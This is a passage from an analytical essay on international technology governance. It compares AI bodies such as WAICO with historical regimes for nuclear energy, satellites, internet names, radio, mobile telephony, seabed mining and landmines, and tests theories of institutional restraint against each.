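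Both accounts of WAICO can be true, because a country can gain useful technology from China while becoming more dependent on it, much as the Gulf states have with the United States. Whether members also gain influence depends on what happens when they disagree with China, the host. If the council amends or rejects something that Beijing wants, that will show that equal votes give members some influence. Outsiders will find it hard to tell agreement from deference if every decision passes by consensus on a draft from the secretariat.

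### Rules beyond Washington and Beijing

Most AI governance involves neither WAICO nor a contested vote. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports on a Cambridge project that analysed 1,041 policy documents from a decade of work by international bodies. Turbov counts nine bodies and names eight: the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, NATO, the G20, the African Union, and the regional groups APEC (Asia-Pacific economies) and ASEAN (Southeast Asia).

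The researchers found that these bodies increasingly agree on what governance should achieve, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection, help for workers and uses of AI in health and climate policy, but differ on how to achieve these goals. They had expected to find that competition between the United States and China had divided the bodies.

Turbov's main example is transparency. Suppose a bank uses AI to refuse someone a loan. In his account, APEC's approach would keep a human official in charge of the decision. ASEAN's would make sure the customer knew AI was involved, while the African Union's would require an explanation that made sense locally and did not rely on foreign technical measures. The G20's would ask the bank's country to follow shared principles but let it choose how. Turbov calls these approaches functionally equivalent because each lets people examine,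 contest and correct a decision. He thinks governments should recognise each other's rules on this basis and stop demanding identical ones.

The equivalence is doubtful in this example. A customer who learns that a machine refused the loan may still have no right to appeal, and a human official may approve whatever the machine recommends. The essay does not compare how often people get a decision corrected under each approach, which we would need to know to judge this.

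Turbov also argues that the bodies reached similar priorities independently because they face similar problems, and so their agreement will survive changes of government. But the bodies share many members and borrow from each other. The United States belongs to six of the eight he names. He also notes that the G20 endorsed the OECD's 2019 principles as a baseline, which is better evidence of the OECD's influence than of independent agreement. Natorski finds that diplomats repeat the same few ideas about AI from one forum to the next, which may also explain why the bodies' documents look alike.

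The study is more convincing about what groups of smaller states can gain by acting together. ASEAN has separate arrangements on AI with the United States, China and India, and has not adopted any of their programmes as its own. Its members would find this harder to do individually. The African Union said in 2022 that Africans should write their own AI policies and ethics, and by 2024 it was asking for global rules that reflect the views of the global South. The Assembly's 2025 resolution aims to close digital divides and include developing countries, but the Group of 77 had also asked for this, so it is unclear how much the African Union influenced the resolution.

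Turbov recommends that governments begin with practical problems in health, education, farming, climate and cybersecurity. In most of these fields, they can carry out their own agreements. African health ministries, for example, could adopt a common test for diagnostic software and refuse to buy any product that failed it, without permission from the United States or China. They have no comparable way to stop a developer in either country from training a dangerous model.

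## What happened when the leading country built the institution?

China founded WAICO while it was behind the United States in AI. After the Second World War, American governments founded, or tried to found, international institutions for nuclear energy, communications satellites and internet names, all fields in which the United States was clearly ahead. These three cases show what other countries wanted in return for joining.

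### Restraint in exchange for consent

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asks what a state does with the "windfall" of power it gains by winning a major war. It can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order they accept. To gain their acceptance, it must convince them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. Ikenberry argues that leading states have increasingly done this since 1815 by joining institutions that limit how they use their power. In return, weaker states accept rules that favour the leader and may outlast its dominance.

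Ikenberry thinks the bargain works best when the gap in power is large, because the leader then has more to offer and the others have more to fear. He thinks it also works better between democracies, because outsiders can see how a democracy makes decisions and can expect its commitments to be hard to reverse. He wrote about settlements after wars, but a new technology can also give one country a sudden lead that it expects to lose.

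Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the account of restraint but doubted that institutions can bind the strongest state. In an exchange of letters the following year, Henry Nau quotes his main objection, that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". Glaser (2019) develops the point, arguing that a powerful state will break a promise despite the damage to its reputation when the stakes are high enough, especially as governments care less about future losses than present ones. Weak states most need protection in these situations. If Schweller and Glaser are right, a leader will usually make concessions that require it to give up little.

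In the same exchange, *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller), Robert Jervis partly defended institutions. He agreed that they rarely stop a major power at the moment of decision, but argued that they influence what it wants and can do long before then. West Germany, for example, never built nuclear weapons, partly because NATO had met many of its needs for security and status. Schweller replied with a test. As the leader declines, states should break the rules less often over time if institutions change their members, but more often if the rules mainly reflect the leader's power.

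An episode therefore supports Ikenberry if the leader accepted a limit that required a sacrifice, and other countries joined or stayed because of that limit. It supports his critics if the limit required little sacrifice, if the leader dropped it when it became inconvenient, or if the other countries would have joined anyway.

### The Baruch Plan

In mid-1946, the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. American officials knew this would not last but disagreed about how long it would take the Soviet Union to catch up. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen wartime research, estimated three to four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought twenty was more likely.

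A government panel, whose most influential member was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had worked out a plan that spring. The panel's main difficulty was that nuclear power requires much the same materials and plants as bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what each government intended to do with them. The panel therefore proposed that an international authority run all the dangerous activities itself. Any country found running a plant for such activities would then be breaking the rules, whatever its intentions.

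Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The text of his speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), sets out these terms:

- The authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest.
- It would take control of the world's uranium and thorium, starting with a survey of where they were.
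- It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would always know more than a government trying to cheat.
- Violators would face swift punishment, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

Baruch had added the part about punishment and the veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the panel had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded the speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

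The order of the steps mattered as much as the terms. The United States would share enough information for the talks to proceed, and more once countries had ratified the treaty. It would hand over control of its nuclear activities in stages. It would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until an "adequate" system of control was working. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order.

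| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First | A treaty creates the authority, which surveys uranium and takes over dangerous plants | A treaty bans the production, possession and use of atomic weapons |
| Later | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | Governments consider how to make sure that everyone obeys the ban |
| Punishment | No veto | The Security Council decides, with the veto |

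Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. If the United States had destroyed its bombs and the Soviet Union had then refused inspections, Washington would have lost its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. If the Soviet Union had opened its mines and laboratories first, it would have revealed how weak it was and given up its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Baruch also did not say who would decide when the controls were adequate. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

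At the end of December, the commission approved a report that followed the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan also needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed it in 1948. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote had no effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

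On paper, Baruch had offered to give up the most powerful weapon in the world and the American monopoly on it. But the United States would have given up most of this only at the end of the process, and its conduct that summer did not suggest that it was preparing to do so. It exploded two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in July. In August a new law stopped American officials from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

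A better offer would probably have failed too. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files, shows that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely and made some concessions, such as Stalin's approval in November 1946 of a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. But Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. In October 1946, a Soviet diplomat also told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

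The American lead was enough to win ten votes but not to win over the one country whose consent the plan needed, and it gave that country a reason to build its own bomb. The case fits Glaser's argument about high stakes, since neither government would trust its survival to an institution. It damages Ikenberry's argument less than it first appears to, because he expects such bargains to be difficult when one of the parties is not a democracy.

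### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

President Dwight Eisenhower made a much more modest proposal in December 1953. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had also tested a thermonuclear device. The United States still had the largest arsenal and the most enriched uranium, but it could no longer offer to give up a monopoly.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. The proposal didn't require any country to disarm first or hand over its nuclear plants. The United States wanted to improve its image, compete with Soviet and British suppliers, and attach conditions to the use of nuclear technology that was going to spread anyway.

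The United States first negotiated the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with seven friendly governments, most of which mined uranium or had nuclear programmes. The Soviet Union was initially unwilling to discuss the agency before a ban on nuclear weapons, but changed its mind. In 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the group, expanding it to twelve. A conference of 81 states approved the statute unanimously that October, and the IAEA came into existence in July 1957.

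The newcomers changed the text. India objected that inspections would apply only to countries that needed help, and not to those with their own uranium and reactors. It did not get equal treatment, but the negotiators narrowed the inspectors' powers over nuclear material that a country produced with the agency's help. They also reserved seats on the governing board for the country with the most advanced nuclear technology in each region, which in practice guaranteed India a seat.

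The United States accepted only minor limits on itself. It had one vote and no veto on the 23-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and could be outvoted on how the agency ran its projects. But the agency inspected only projects that it had helped or that governments had asked it to inspect. It could not inspect American weapons plants, and it could inspect ordinary American power stations only if the US government volunteered them.

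The prospect of nuclear technology attracted other governments, many of which saw it as the future of electricity. The United States promised the IAEA 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Hardly any governments asked for it, because they could get reactors and fuel more easily from the United States directly. By the end of the 1950s, the United States had made bilateral agreements on nuclear cooperation with about forty countries, and it often did the inspections itself. Access to nuclear technology therefore explains why countries wanted a relationship with the United States better than it explains why they wanted to join the IAEA. Membership required little of them and gave them a say in future rules, and few wanted to be absent.

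The agency became more important in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began to support the inspections it had previously resisted. Both superpowers now worried about more countries getting the bomb, and an organisation with trained inspectors and a broad membership already existed. Jervis's argument fits this case well, because the IAEA had not restrained either superpower but gave them an option they would otherwise have had to create from nothing.

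### Ireland and the non-proliferation treaty

Ireland, a small neutral country, was the first to press the superpowers on this point. In October 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN General Assembly to recognise the danger of more states acquiring nuclear weapons. In committee, 37 states voted for the main paragraph and none against, but 44 abstained, including the United States and its NATO allies. The United States wanted to keep the option of sharing nuclear weapons with those allies. Aiken withdrew the draft and returned with a new one each year.

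| Year | Result of the Irish proposal | Superpowers |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 37–0 on one paragraph, 44 abstentions; withdrawn | United States abstained |
| 1959 | Adopted 68–0, 12 abstentions | United States in favour, Soviet Union abstained |
| 1960 | Adopted 68–0, 26 abstentions | Soviet Union in favour, United States abstained |
| 1961 | Adopted without opposition | Both accepted it |

The 1961 resolution called on nuclear states not to hand control of their weapons to others, and on other states not to make or acquire any. This wording let the United States keep weapons in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them. Aiken had found terms both superpowers could accept, which is what Young means by entrepreneurial leadership. Ireland had no nuclear programme and belonged to neither alliance, so neither side had much reason to suspect a trick.

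Serious negotiations on a treaty began only after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text after the United States gave up a plan for a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet. The General Assembly endorsed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and Ireland was the first country to ratify it. The superpowers would probably have wanted such a treaty in the 1960s even without Aiken, but he set out the bargain several years before they were ready for it, and the treaty's central obligations resemble those of his 1961 resolution.

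The treaty is very unequal. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons and promised only to negotiate about disarmament "in good faith". The others had to forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. West Germany and Japan complained that this would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, since inspectors might learn commercial secrets. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson therefore offered to let the IAEA inspect American civilian plants as well, though the offer did not affect American weapons.

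Most states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they benefited from their neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons, because they wanted access to civilian nuclear technology, or because an ally already protected them. The nuclear powers' concessions helped a little. Non-nuclear states insisted on limiting the treaty to 25 years at first, which let them reconsider if the nuclear powers did not keep their promises. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, although the nuclear powers still had thousands of weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel, which most valued the option of building a bomb, never joined.

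### INTELSAT

The United States could launch communications satellites alone, but from the start it needed partners to connect calls to other countries. By 1964, American companies and NASA had shown that satellites could carry telephone calls and television between continents, and only the United States and the Soviet Union had rockets that could launch them. A call from New York to Paris also needed a ground station in France and the cooperation of the French telephone authority.

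In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to represent the United States in an international satellite system. In August 1964 a group of mostly Western governments signed interim agreements for what became INTELSAT, a jointly owned satellite network. Each country's telephone authority or company paid a share of the cost and held the same share of the votes. The negotiators based the shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic.

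| Investors in 1964 | Share of investment and votes |
|---|---|
| Comsat (United States) | 61.0% |
| Western European members together | 30.5% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5% |

Comsat had 61% of the votes but could not take important decisions alone. These required at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5% in all. With Canada, Australia and Japan, Comsat had only 69.5%, so the Europeans could block a decision if they stayed united. For some decisions that had been held up for 60 days, however, the required margin fell to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of those three countries. Nothing important could pass without Comsat, and new members could never reduce its share below 50.6%. Comsat also managed the system for all the members.

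European governments disliked these terms. They wanted contracts for their own aerospace companies, and in 1963 they had formed a joint negotiating group so that Washington could not deal with them one by one. They signed anyway, because the Americans had the rockets and could begin with a few partners, while Europe was many years from having a system of its own. This was go-it-alone power of the kind Gruber describes, although the countries that joined also gained a useful service, which they could not have had soon on other terms.

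The Europeans did win an important promise that the 1964 agreements would be temporary and that members would start negotiating permanent ones by 1969. INTELSAT launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in 1965, and had grown to nearly 70 members by the time the conference opened in Washington. The newcomers, many of them developing countries, complained mainly that Comsat was at once the largest owner, the largest customer and the manager, and that American companies won most of the contracts.

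The members agreed on a new constitution in 1971, which took effect in 1973:

- A member's investment would follow its actual use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, whatever it had invested.
- The board could take major decisions with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or with the support of all but three of its members regardless of their weight.
- All governments got one vote each in a new assembly, though its powers were mostly advisory.
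- Comsat would hand over management to an international staff by the end of the decade.

The cap on votes was a smaller concession by the United States than it appears, because Comsat's share of the traffic was falling as other countries made more use of the satellites. By the early 1980s that share was about a quarter. The voting rule was a larger concession because the United States could no longer block a decision alone. Its 40% of the votes could stop a two-thirds majority, but the rest of the board could still override it unless at least three other members took its side.

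INTELSAT is the best evidence for Ikenberry's argument among these cases. The United States conceded control of a successful organisation in 1971, after agreeing in 1964 to discuss doing so, and the organisation kept growing, to more than 100 members by the 1980s. But the concession cannot explain why the first 70 or so members joined, because they joined under the old rules. It more plausibly explains why the Europeans stayed committed to a global system while they developed their own rockets and regional satellites.

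The Soviet alternative suggests that equal votes attract few members without a good service. The Soviet Union had declined to join INTELSAT in 1964. In 1971 it and eight allies founded Intersputnik, in which each member had one vote. On paper this was much fairer than INTELSAT, but the network was smaller, it reached fewer of the places that people wanted to call, and few countries outside the Soviet bloc joined in its early years. Many governments would also have avoided a Soviet organisation for political reasons, whatever its rules.

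Schweller's test gives a less favorable result. The first large challenge to INTELSAT's position came from its founder, the United States. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan decided that private American satellite systems competing with INTELSAT on international routes were in the national interest. The agreement did not forbid this, but it required members to consult INTELSAT so that such systems would not cause it significant economic harm. The United States followed this procedure, but many members still saw the decision as a retreat from the single global system that Washington had persuaded them to join. By then the United States had far fewer votes in INTELSAT, and American companies wanted to compete with it.

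### ICANN

The internet's naming system began as an American project, and other countries were using it long before anyone asked them to agree to its rules. To find a website, a computer ultimately relies on the root zone, a master list of where to find the servers for endings such as .com, .de and .jp. In the 1990s, Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, maintained much of this system under contracts with the US government. American organisations also ran ten of the thirteen sets of root servers that publish the list.

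The Clinton administration decided in 1998 to hand the work to a private non-profit organisation. It did not want a UN agency to take over, and it thought companies and engineers would adapt faster than governments. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was founded in California that September. Its board included people from several continents, and governments could advise it through a committee. The US Department of Commerce kept a contract with ICANN and approved each change to the root zone. The department expected to give up this role by 2000.

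In principle, the US Department of Commerce could have removed another country's domain from the internet, although it never did. China, Brazil, Iran and others objected to this power at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in 2003. The governments could not agree on what to do, so they asked for a working group, which proposed four models in 2005.

That June the United States reversed its earlier plan and announced that it would keep its role in approving changes. In August it asked ICANN to delay a new .xxx domain for pornography after complaints from American conservative groups. Some other governments also had doubts about the domain, but the request helped critics who had long warned that Washington could interfere. The European Union then proposed giving governments a larger role in setting principles for the system, which left the United States nearly isolated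 among the main negotiators.

At the second summit, in Tunis in November 2005, the United States gave up very little. Governments agreed that no country should interfere in decisions about another country's domain, and they created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting without power to make rules. ICANN and the American contract stayed as they were. The critics had votes and a reasonable complaint, but their alternative was to build a separate root zone, which would have risked cutting their own users off from parts of the internet. That risk gave the United States a strong position without it needing to make threats.

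### Dubai and the American handover

The opponents tried again in December 2012, when the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone and data traffic. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments equal rights to manage internet names and numbers. They withdrew the proposal, and the final treaty did not mention ICANN. But some governments feared that others would use the treaty's provisions on spam and network security to justify censorship, and a separate resolution encouraged the ITU to take a greater interest in the internet.

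ITU conferences normally work by consensus, but on the second-to-last evening of this one, Iran called for a vote on a paragraph about states' access to telecommunications. It passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions, and the United States then announced that it would not sign the treaty. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so, including Russia, China, Brazil and most African and Arab countries. The 55 that did not included the United States, Japan, Canada, India, Kenya and the entire European Union. The signatories had no way to apply the treaty to the countries where most of the large internet companies and network operators were based.

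The Dubai split shows that American allies and some developing countries preferred the existing system, in which the United States kept its special role, to one that gave governments more power. They sided with the United States without needing a concession, since many feared what Russia and China would do with more influence and the internet was working well for them.

Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in 2013 weakened this support. The contract with ICANN had nothing to do with the surveillance, but the disclosures made it harder to argue that the United States was a neutral guardian of the internet. That October, the heads of ICANN and the main technical organisations jointly called for ICANN to become more international. Brazil, whose president had been a target of the surveillance, announced a conference on the subject. In March 2014 the Commerce Department said it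 would give up its role if the internet community could agree on a replacement. The replacement needed broad support and had to keep the naming system secure, stable and open. The department said it would not accept one led by governments or an intergovernmental organisation.

Companies, engineers, user groups and government representatives took two years to agree on a plan for the handover. The plan let them jointly remove ICANN's directors and reject its budget. These powers were meant to replace the American contract as the ultimate check on ICANN. Republican senators tried to stop the handover and four states sued, but a federal judge refused to block it. The contract expired on 1 October 2016.

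Schweller and Glaser could point out that the United States gave up a power it had barely used, sixteen years later than planned, and on terms that kept rival governments from acquiring it. ICANN is still a Californian organisation under American law. But the handover did limit the United States, since a later administration cannot take the power back simply by renewing a contract. The handover also removed the main argument that had united China and Russia with democracies such as Brazil. India's government had already declared its support for ICANN's model in 2015, while the handover was being prepared.

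The shared benefit explains why countries use the system better than the handover does. Hardly any had left before 2016, when the American role was most controversial, and those that trust the United States least have stayed since. Russia passed a law in 2019 providing for a national system of internet names and has rehearsed running its networks separately, but its users still depend on the common root zone to reach most websites abroad.

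## What happened when other countries built the institution?

Germany started an international regime for radio, a group of European telephone operators started one for mobile phones, Malta for the deep seabed, and Canada for landmines. The leading country or company had not asked for any of them. Radio companies and mobile operators in the leading countries eventually followed the new rules. The United States took part in the seabed and landmine negotiations but has stayed outside both regimes.

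### Radio

In the early 1900s, Guglielmo Marconi's British company led the world in wireless telegraphy, which let ships exchange messages with the shore. The company usually leased its sets to shipowners and supplied the operators, whom it told not to communicate with stations that used rival equipment, except in emergencies. This gave shipowners a reason to choose the supplier with the most coastal stations, which was Marconi. The company argued that it had built those stations at great expense and that its rivals were infringing its patents.

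In 1902 Prince Heinrich of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, tried to send President Theodore Roosevelt a telegram of thanks from the liner Deutschland. The Marconi operators on the American coast would not take the message because the ship carried German equipment. The German government also had strategic reasons to object, since Britain already dominated shipping and undersea telegraph cables, and a British radio monopoly would have been a military threat.

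Germany invited eight other governments to Berlin in August 1903. According to a history by George Codding that the ITU quotes, the head of the German delegation criticised Marconi's practices directly and said that rules should prevent anyone from imposing one system on the others. Seven of the nine delegations, including the American one, proposed that coastal stations should serve all ships, whatever equipment they carried. Britain and Italy led the opposition, and neither is listed as a supporter in the protocol reprinted in Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). Italy had agreed to use only Marconi's equipment in return for access to his patents.

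About 30 states met in Berlin in 1906 and turned the proposal into a convention. It required ships and coastal stations to exchange messages regardless of equipment, and its annex contained the first version of what the ITU now calls the Radio Regulations. But the British and Italians had won two concessions:

- The duty of ships to communicate with each other went into a separate agreement, which Britain and Italy did not sign.
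- A government could exempt some of its coastal stations if it opened others nearby to everyone.

Even so, a British parliamentary committee only narrowly recommended ratification, in 1907. Britain had required radio stations to have a licence since 1904, so it could make Marconi comply. In 1909 the British Post Office bought the company's coastal stations.

The United States signed the convention in 1906, but the Senate did not approve it until April 1912, when it became clear that American delegates could not otherwise take a proper part in the next conference. By then Congress had adopted much of the rule through a 1910 law, which required large passenger ships to carry radio sets from suppliers that had agreed in writing to exchange messages with other systems.

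The next conference opened in London in June 1912, two months after the Titanic sank. Nobody objected to compulsory exchange any longer, and the Marconi company announced that it had given up its old policy. The sinking made it easier to agree on stricter safety rules, such as a continuous radio watch on certain ships. But it probably does not explain why Marconi changed its policy, because the company had already settled with Telefunken, its main German rival, in 1911.

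Refusing to exchange messages became less attractive as other countries required stations to serve everyone. Suppose a shipping route has ten coastal stations, six run by Marconi and four by its rivals. If neither side accepts the other's messages, a Marconi set reaches six stations and a rival set reaches four, so most shipowners choose Marconi. But if two of the Marconi stations are in countries that require them to serve everyone, a rival set also reaches six, and Marconi loses its advantage even if Britain has not joined. If Marconi then agrees to exchange messages, its sets reach all ten.

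Germany was behind Marconi, but it had a large navy, a growing merchant fleet and its own radio industry, which stood to gain from the rule. It also needed support from other governments with authority over coastal stations, and the American delegation's support in 1903 showed that Britain could not count on the other large maritime countries. Marconi remained commercially successful because it could still sell its equipment and services under the rule.

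### Mobile telephony

No country was clearly ahead in mobile telephony when European operators began work on a common digital standard in 1982. American engineers had invented the cellular network, and Motorola, also American, had made the first handheld mobile phone. Japan had opened the first commercial cellular network in 1979. The Nordic countries had a shared system from 1981, and a thesis by Manninen attributes their "tremendous lead" to the view that technology should serve society's needs.

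The United States had one important advantage over Europe because its analogue phones all used the same standard, while a British phone did not work in France or Germany. The Nordic and Dutch operators proposed a group, the Groupe Spécial Mobile (GSM), to design a system for the whole continent. Dupuis (2007) recalls in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* that most operators were then state-owned monopolies that also regulated the industry and protected their national manufacturers. These roles gave them reasons to disagree, but also let a few officials commit a whole country.

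France and Germany initially preferred a different radio design from most of the other countries, one their own manufacturers were working on. They gave way in May 1987, when their ministers and those of Italy and Britain signed a declaration in Bonn that backed the common design and called for an agreement among operators. The Science Museum holds the *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*.

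That September, 15 operators from 13 countries signed the agreement in Copenhagen. They promised to build their next networks to the common standard and open them in 1991. According to Ericsson's company history *All agreed*, the promise to use one standard created a market large enough for manufacturers to plan their investments, and the date gave the project momentum. Without the agreement, each operator would have had a reason to wait until others had ordered equipment and brought down the price. The European Community also reserved radio frequencies for GSM, so operators could count on neighbouring countries to make the same ones available.

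The operators completed the first set of specifications in 1988 and signed ten contracts for network equipment that autumn (Hillebrand 2007, *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development*). Most commercial services started slightly late, in 1992. By the end of that year, 13 networks were running in seven countries or territories (Tech Insider, *GSM Milestones*).

In 1988 the American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, instead let operators choose their own digital technology, and it imposed no standard when it auctioned new frequencies in the 1990s. By the end of that decade, American operators were using four incompatible digital systems, including GSM.

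Operators outside Europe adopted GSM though they had no obligation to Europe. Australia's Telstra joined the operators' agreement in 1992, and China had GSM networks by the middle of the decade. Two of the largest American operators, AT&T Wireless and Cingular, started moving their networks to GSM in the early 2000s. *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007), from the industry association GSMA, counted more than 2.5 billion users and 700 operators in 218 countries and territories. GSM then accounted for roughly four-fifths of the world's mobile subscriptions.

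Japan also had a single national digital mobile standard in the 1990s, but hardly anyone outside Japan used it, which suggests that choosing one standard was not enough. Europe's standard had many more countries behind it from the start. Foreign operators that bought GSM equipment could choose between several manufacturers, and their customers could use their phones when they travelled to Europe. Each new network made the standard more useful to the next country. The Brussels Effect does not usually depend on an effect this strong.

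American companies did well out of GSM despite their government's policy. Motorola held many of the patents needed to build GSM equipment, so other manufacturers had to make licensing deals with it. Qualcomm, another American company, had developed a more efficient radio technique, CDMA, for one of the competing American systems. European and Japanese engineers used a version of it in GSM's successor, and Qualcomm collected royalties. The American policy therefore helped to produce a better technology, even though the European agreement produced the larger market.

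### The deep seabed

Malta, which had no seabed mining industry, started the negotiations over who owns the minerals on the deep ocean floor. In November 1967 its UN ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the seabed outside national waters as the "common heritage of mankind". Potato-sized lumps of rock on the Pacific floor contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, and many people at the time expected companies to start mining them soon. Most of the companies with the technology to do this came from the United States, Canada, western Europe and Japan. In trials in the 1970s, they raised some of the lumps to the surface.

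The UN conference that began in 1973 dealt with nearly every use of the sea. According to a history of the convention published by the UN, negotiators sought a package that each country would think worth accepting despite disliking some of its provisions. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits, coastal states wanted control of fishing and oil up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and developing countries wanted a share of the seabed's wealth.

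The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave control of deep-sea mining to a new International Seabed Authority. A company that wanted to mine had to survey enough seabed for two sites and let the Authority keep one of them. The Authority could also require the company to sell its technology to the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, and to obey limits on production. Every member state had one vote in the Authority's assembly. The United States had no guaranteed seat on the smaller council, although the Soviet bloc had three.

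President Reagan's administration asked for changes to the convention and got only some of them. It then requested a vote, which ended the conference's attempt to reach consensus, according to a United Nations caption from that day. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, as did Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, whose reasons were unrelated to mining. Britain, West Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union abstained, while France and Japan voted in favour.

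The package did not bring the United States into the convention because Washington could get the parts it wanted without accepting the rest. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea, and claimed a 200-mile economic zone. Most other countries accepted this because they wanted the same rules. A 1980 law already allowed the United States to license American companies to mine in international waters, and several allies had similar laws.

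The developing countries had the votes to create the Authority but needed rich countries to fund it and companies to mine. By November 1993, 60 states had ratified the convention, enough for it to take effect a year later, but almost none were large industrial economies. Metal prices had also fallen, so there was no mining revenue to share. Governments therefore rewrote the mining rules in a July 1994 agreement.

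| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners could have to sell it to the Enterprise | No compulsory transfer |
| Production | Limits to protect mining on land | No limits of this kind |
| The Enterprise | Members had to help finance it | It must start with joint ventures, without compulsory funding |
| Council | No guaranteed American seat | A seat for the largest economy, if it joins, and groups of members able to block decisions |

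The agreement brought in Germany, Japan, France and Britain within a few years. President Clinton signed it, but the Senate has never voted on it, so the United States has remained outside despite getting most of what it had asked for. Lockheed Martin had held American exploration licences since the 1980s, but in the 2010s it obtained new rights from the Authority through a British subsidiary. It told the Senate that such large investments needed the clear legal rights that only the treaty offered.

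That constraint is now weaker. In April 2025 President Trump ordered faster American licensing for seabed mining in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had been working through the Authority, applied to the United States through an American subsidiary. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the part of the Pacific that attracts the most commercial interest, companies have applied for or received American rights to an area about half the size of the one the Authority has designated for mining. Alberts and Alegría found in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that some of these areas overlap with areas the Authority has under contract and areas it reserves for developing countries.

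The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, says that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas. It has certified an exploration application from The Metals Company's American subsidiary, and conservation groups are challenging that certification in court (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). NOAA expects to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify the company's combined application to explore and mine (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Certification would only allow the application to go forward to an environmental review (PJ Media, *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track*, 2026). A NOAA official promised the first mining permit within a year, according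 to an industry newsletter (van Dyke, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*).

No company has mined the deep seabed commercially under either system. The Authority has issued exploration contracts for 25 years, but its members have not finished the rules for mining, and 46 countries want to hold the industry back because of the environmental risks. Malta's proposal has led to a lasting institution and a legal principle, but no wealth to share. Low metal prices and technical difficulty may explain the lack of mining better than the convention does.

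American permits would be a much harder test of the principle. The convention forbids its members to recognise mining rights acquired outside it, so members could refuse to process the minerals or to let the ships into their ports. If they refuse, American companies will need their own processing plants and may struggle to find investors. If members buy the metal anyway, the Authority will have lost most of its power over companies that can get an American permit.

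### Landmines

The landmine negotiations were about giving up a weapon, and military power rather than advanced technology set the leading countries apart. Anti-personnel mines are cheap and simple to make. The United States, Russia and China had some of the largest stockpiles, and a worldwide ban would eventually have to include them. In 1994, President Clinton had called for the eventual elimination of these mines, but formal negotiations had produced only new restrictions on their use. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's permanent forum for disarmament talks, needed every member's consent, so any large producer could block a ban.

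In October 1996 Canada hosted a conference of 50 states that wanted to go further. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *International Strategy Conference* describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by calling for a treaty within about a year. Canada then worked with a core group that included Austria, Norway, Mexico and South Africa. Austria prepared the draft. In December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to none, with 10 abstentions, to support the idea of a ban, according to the Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*.

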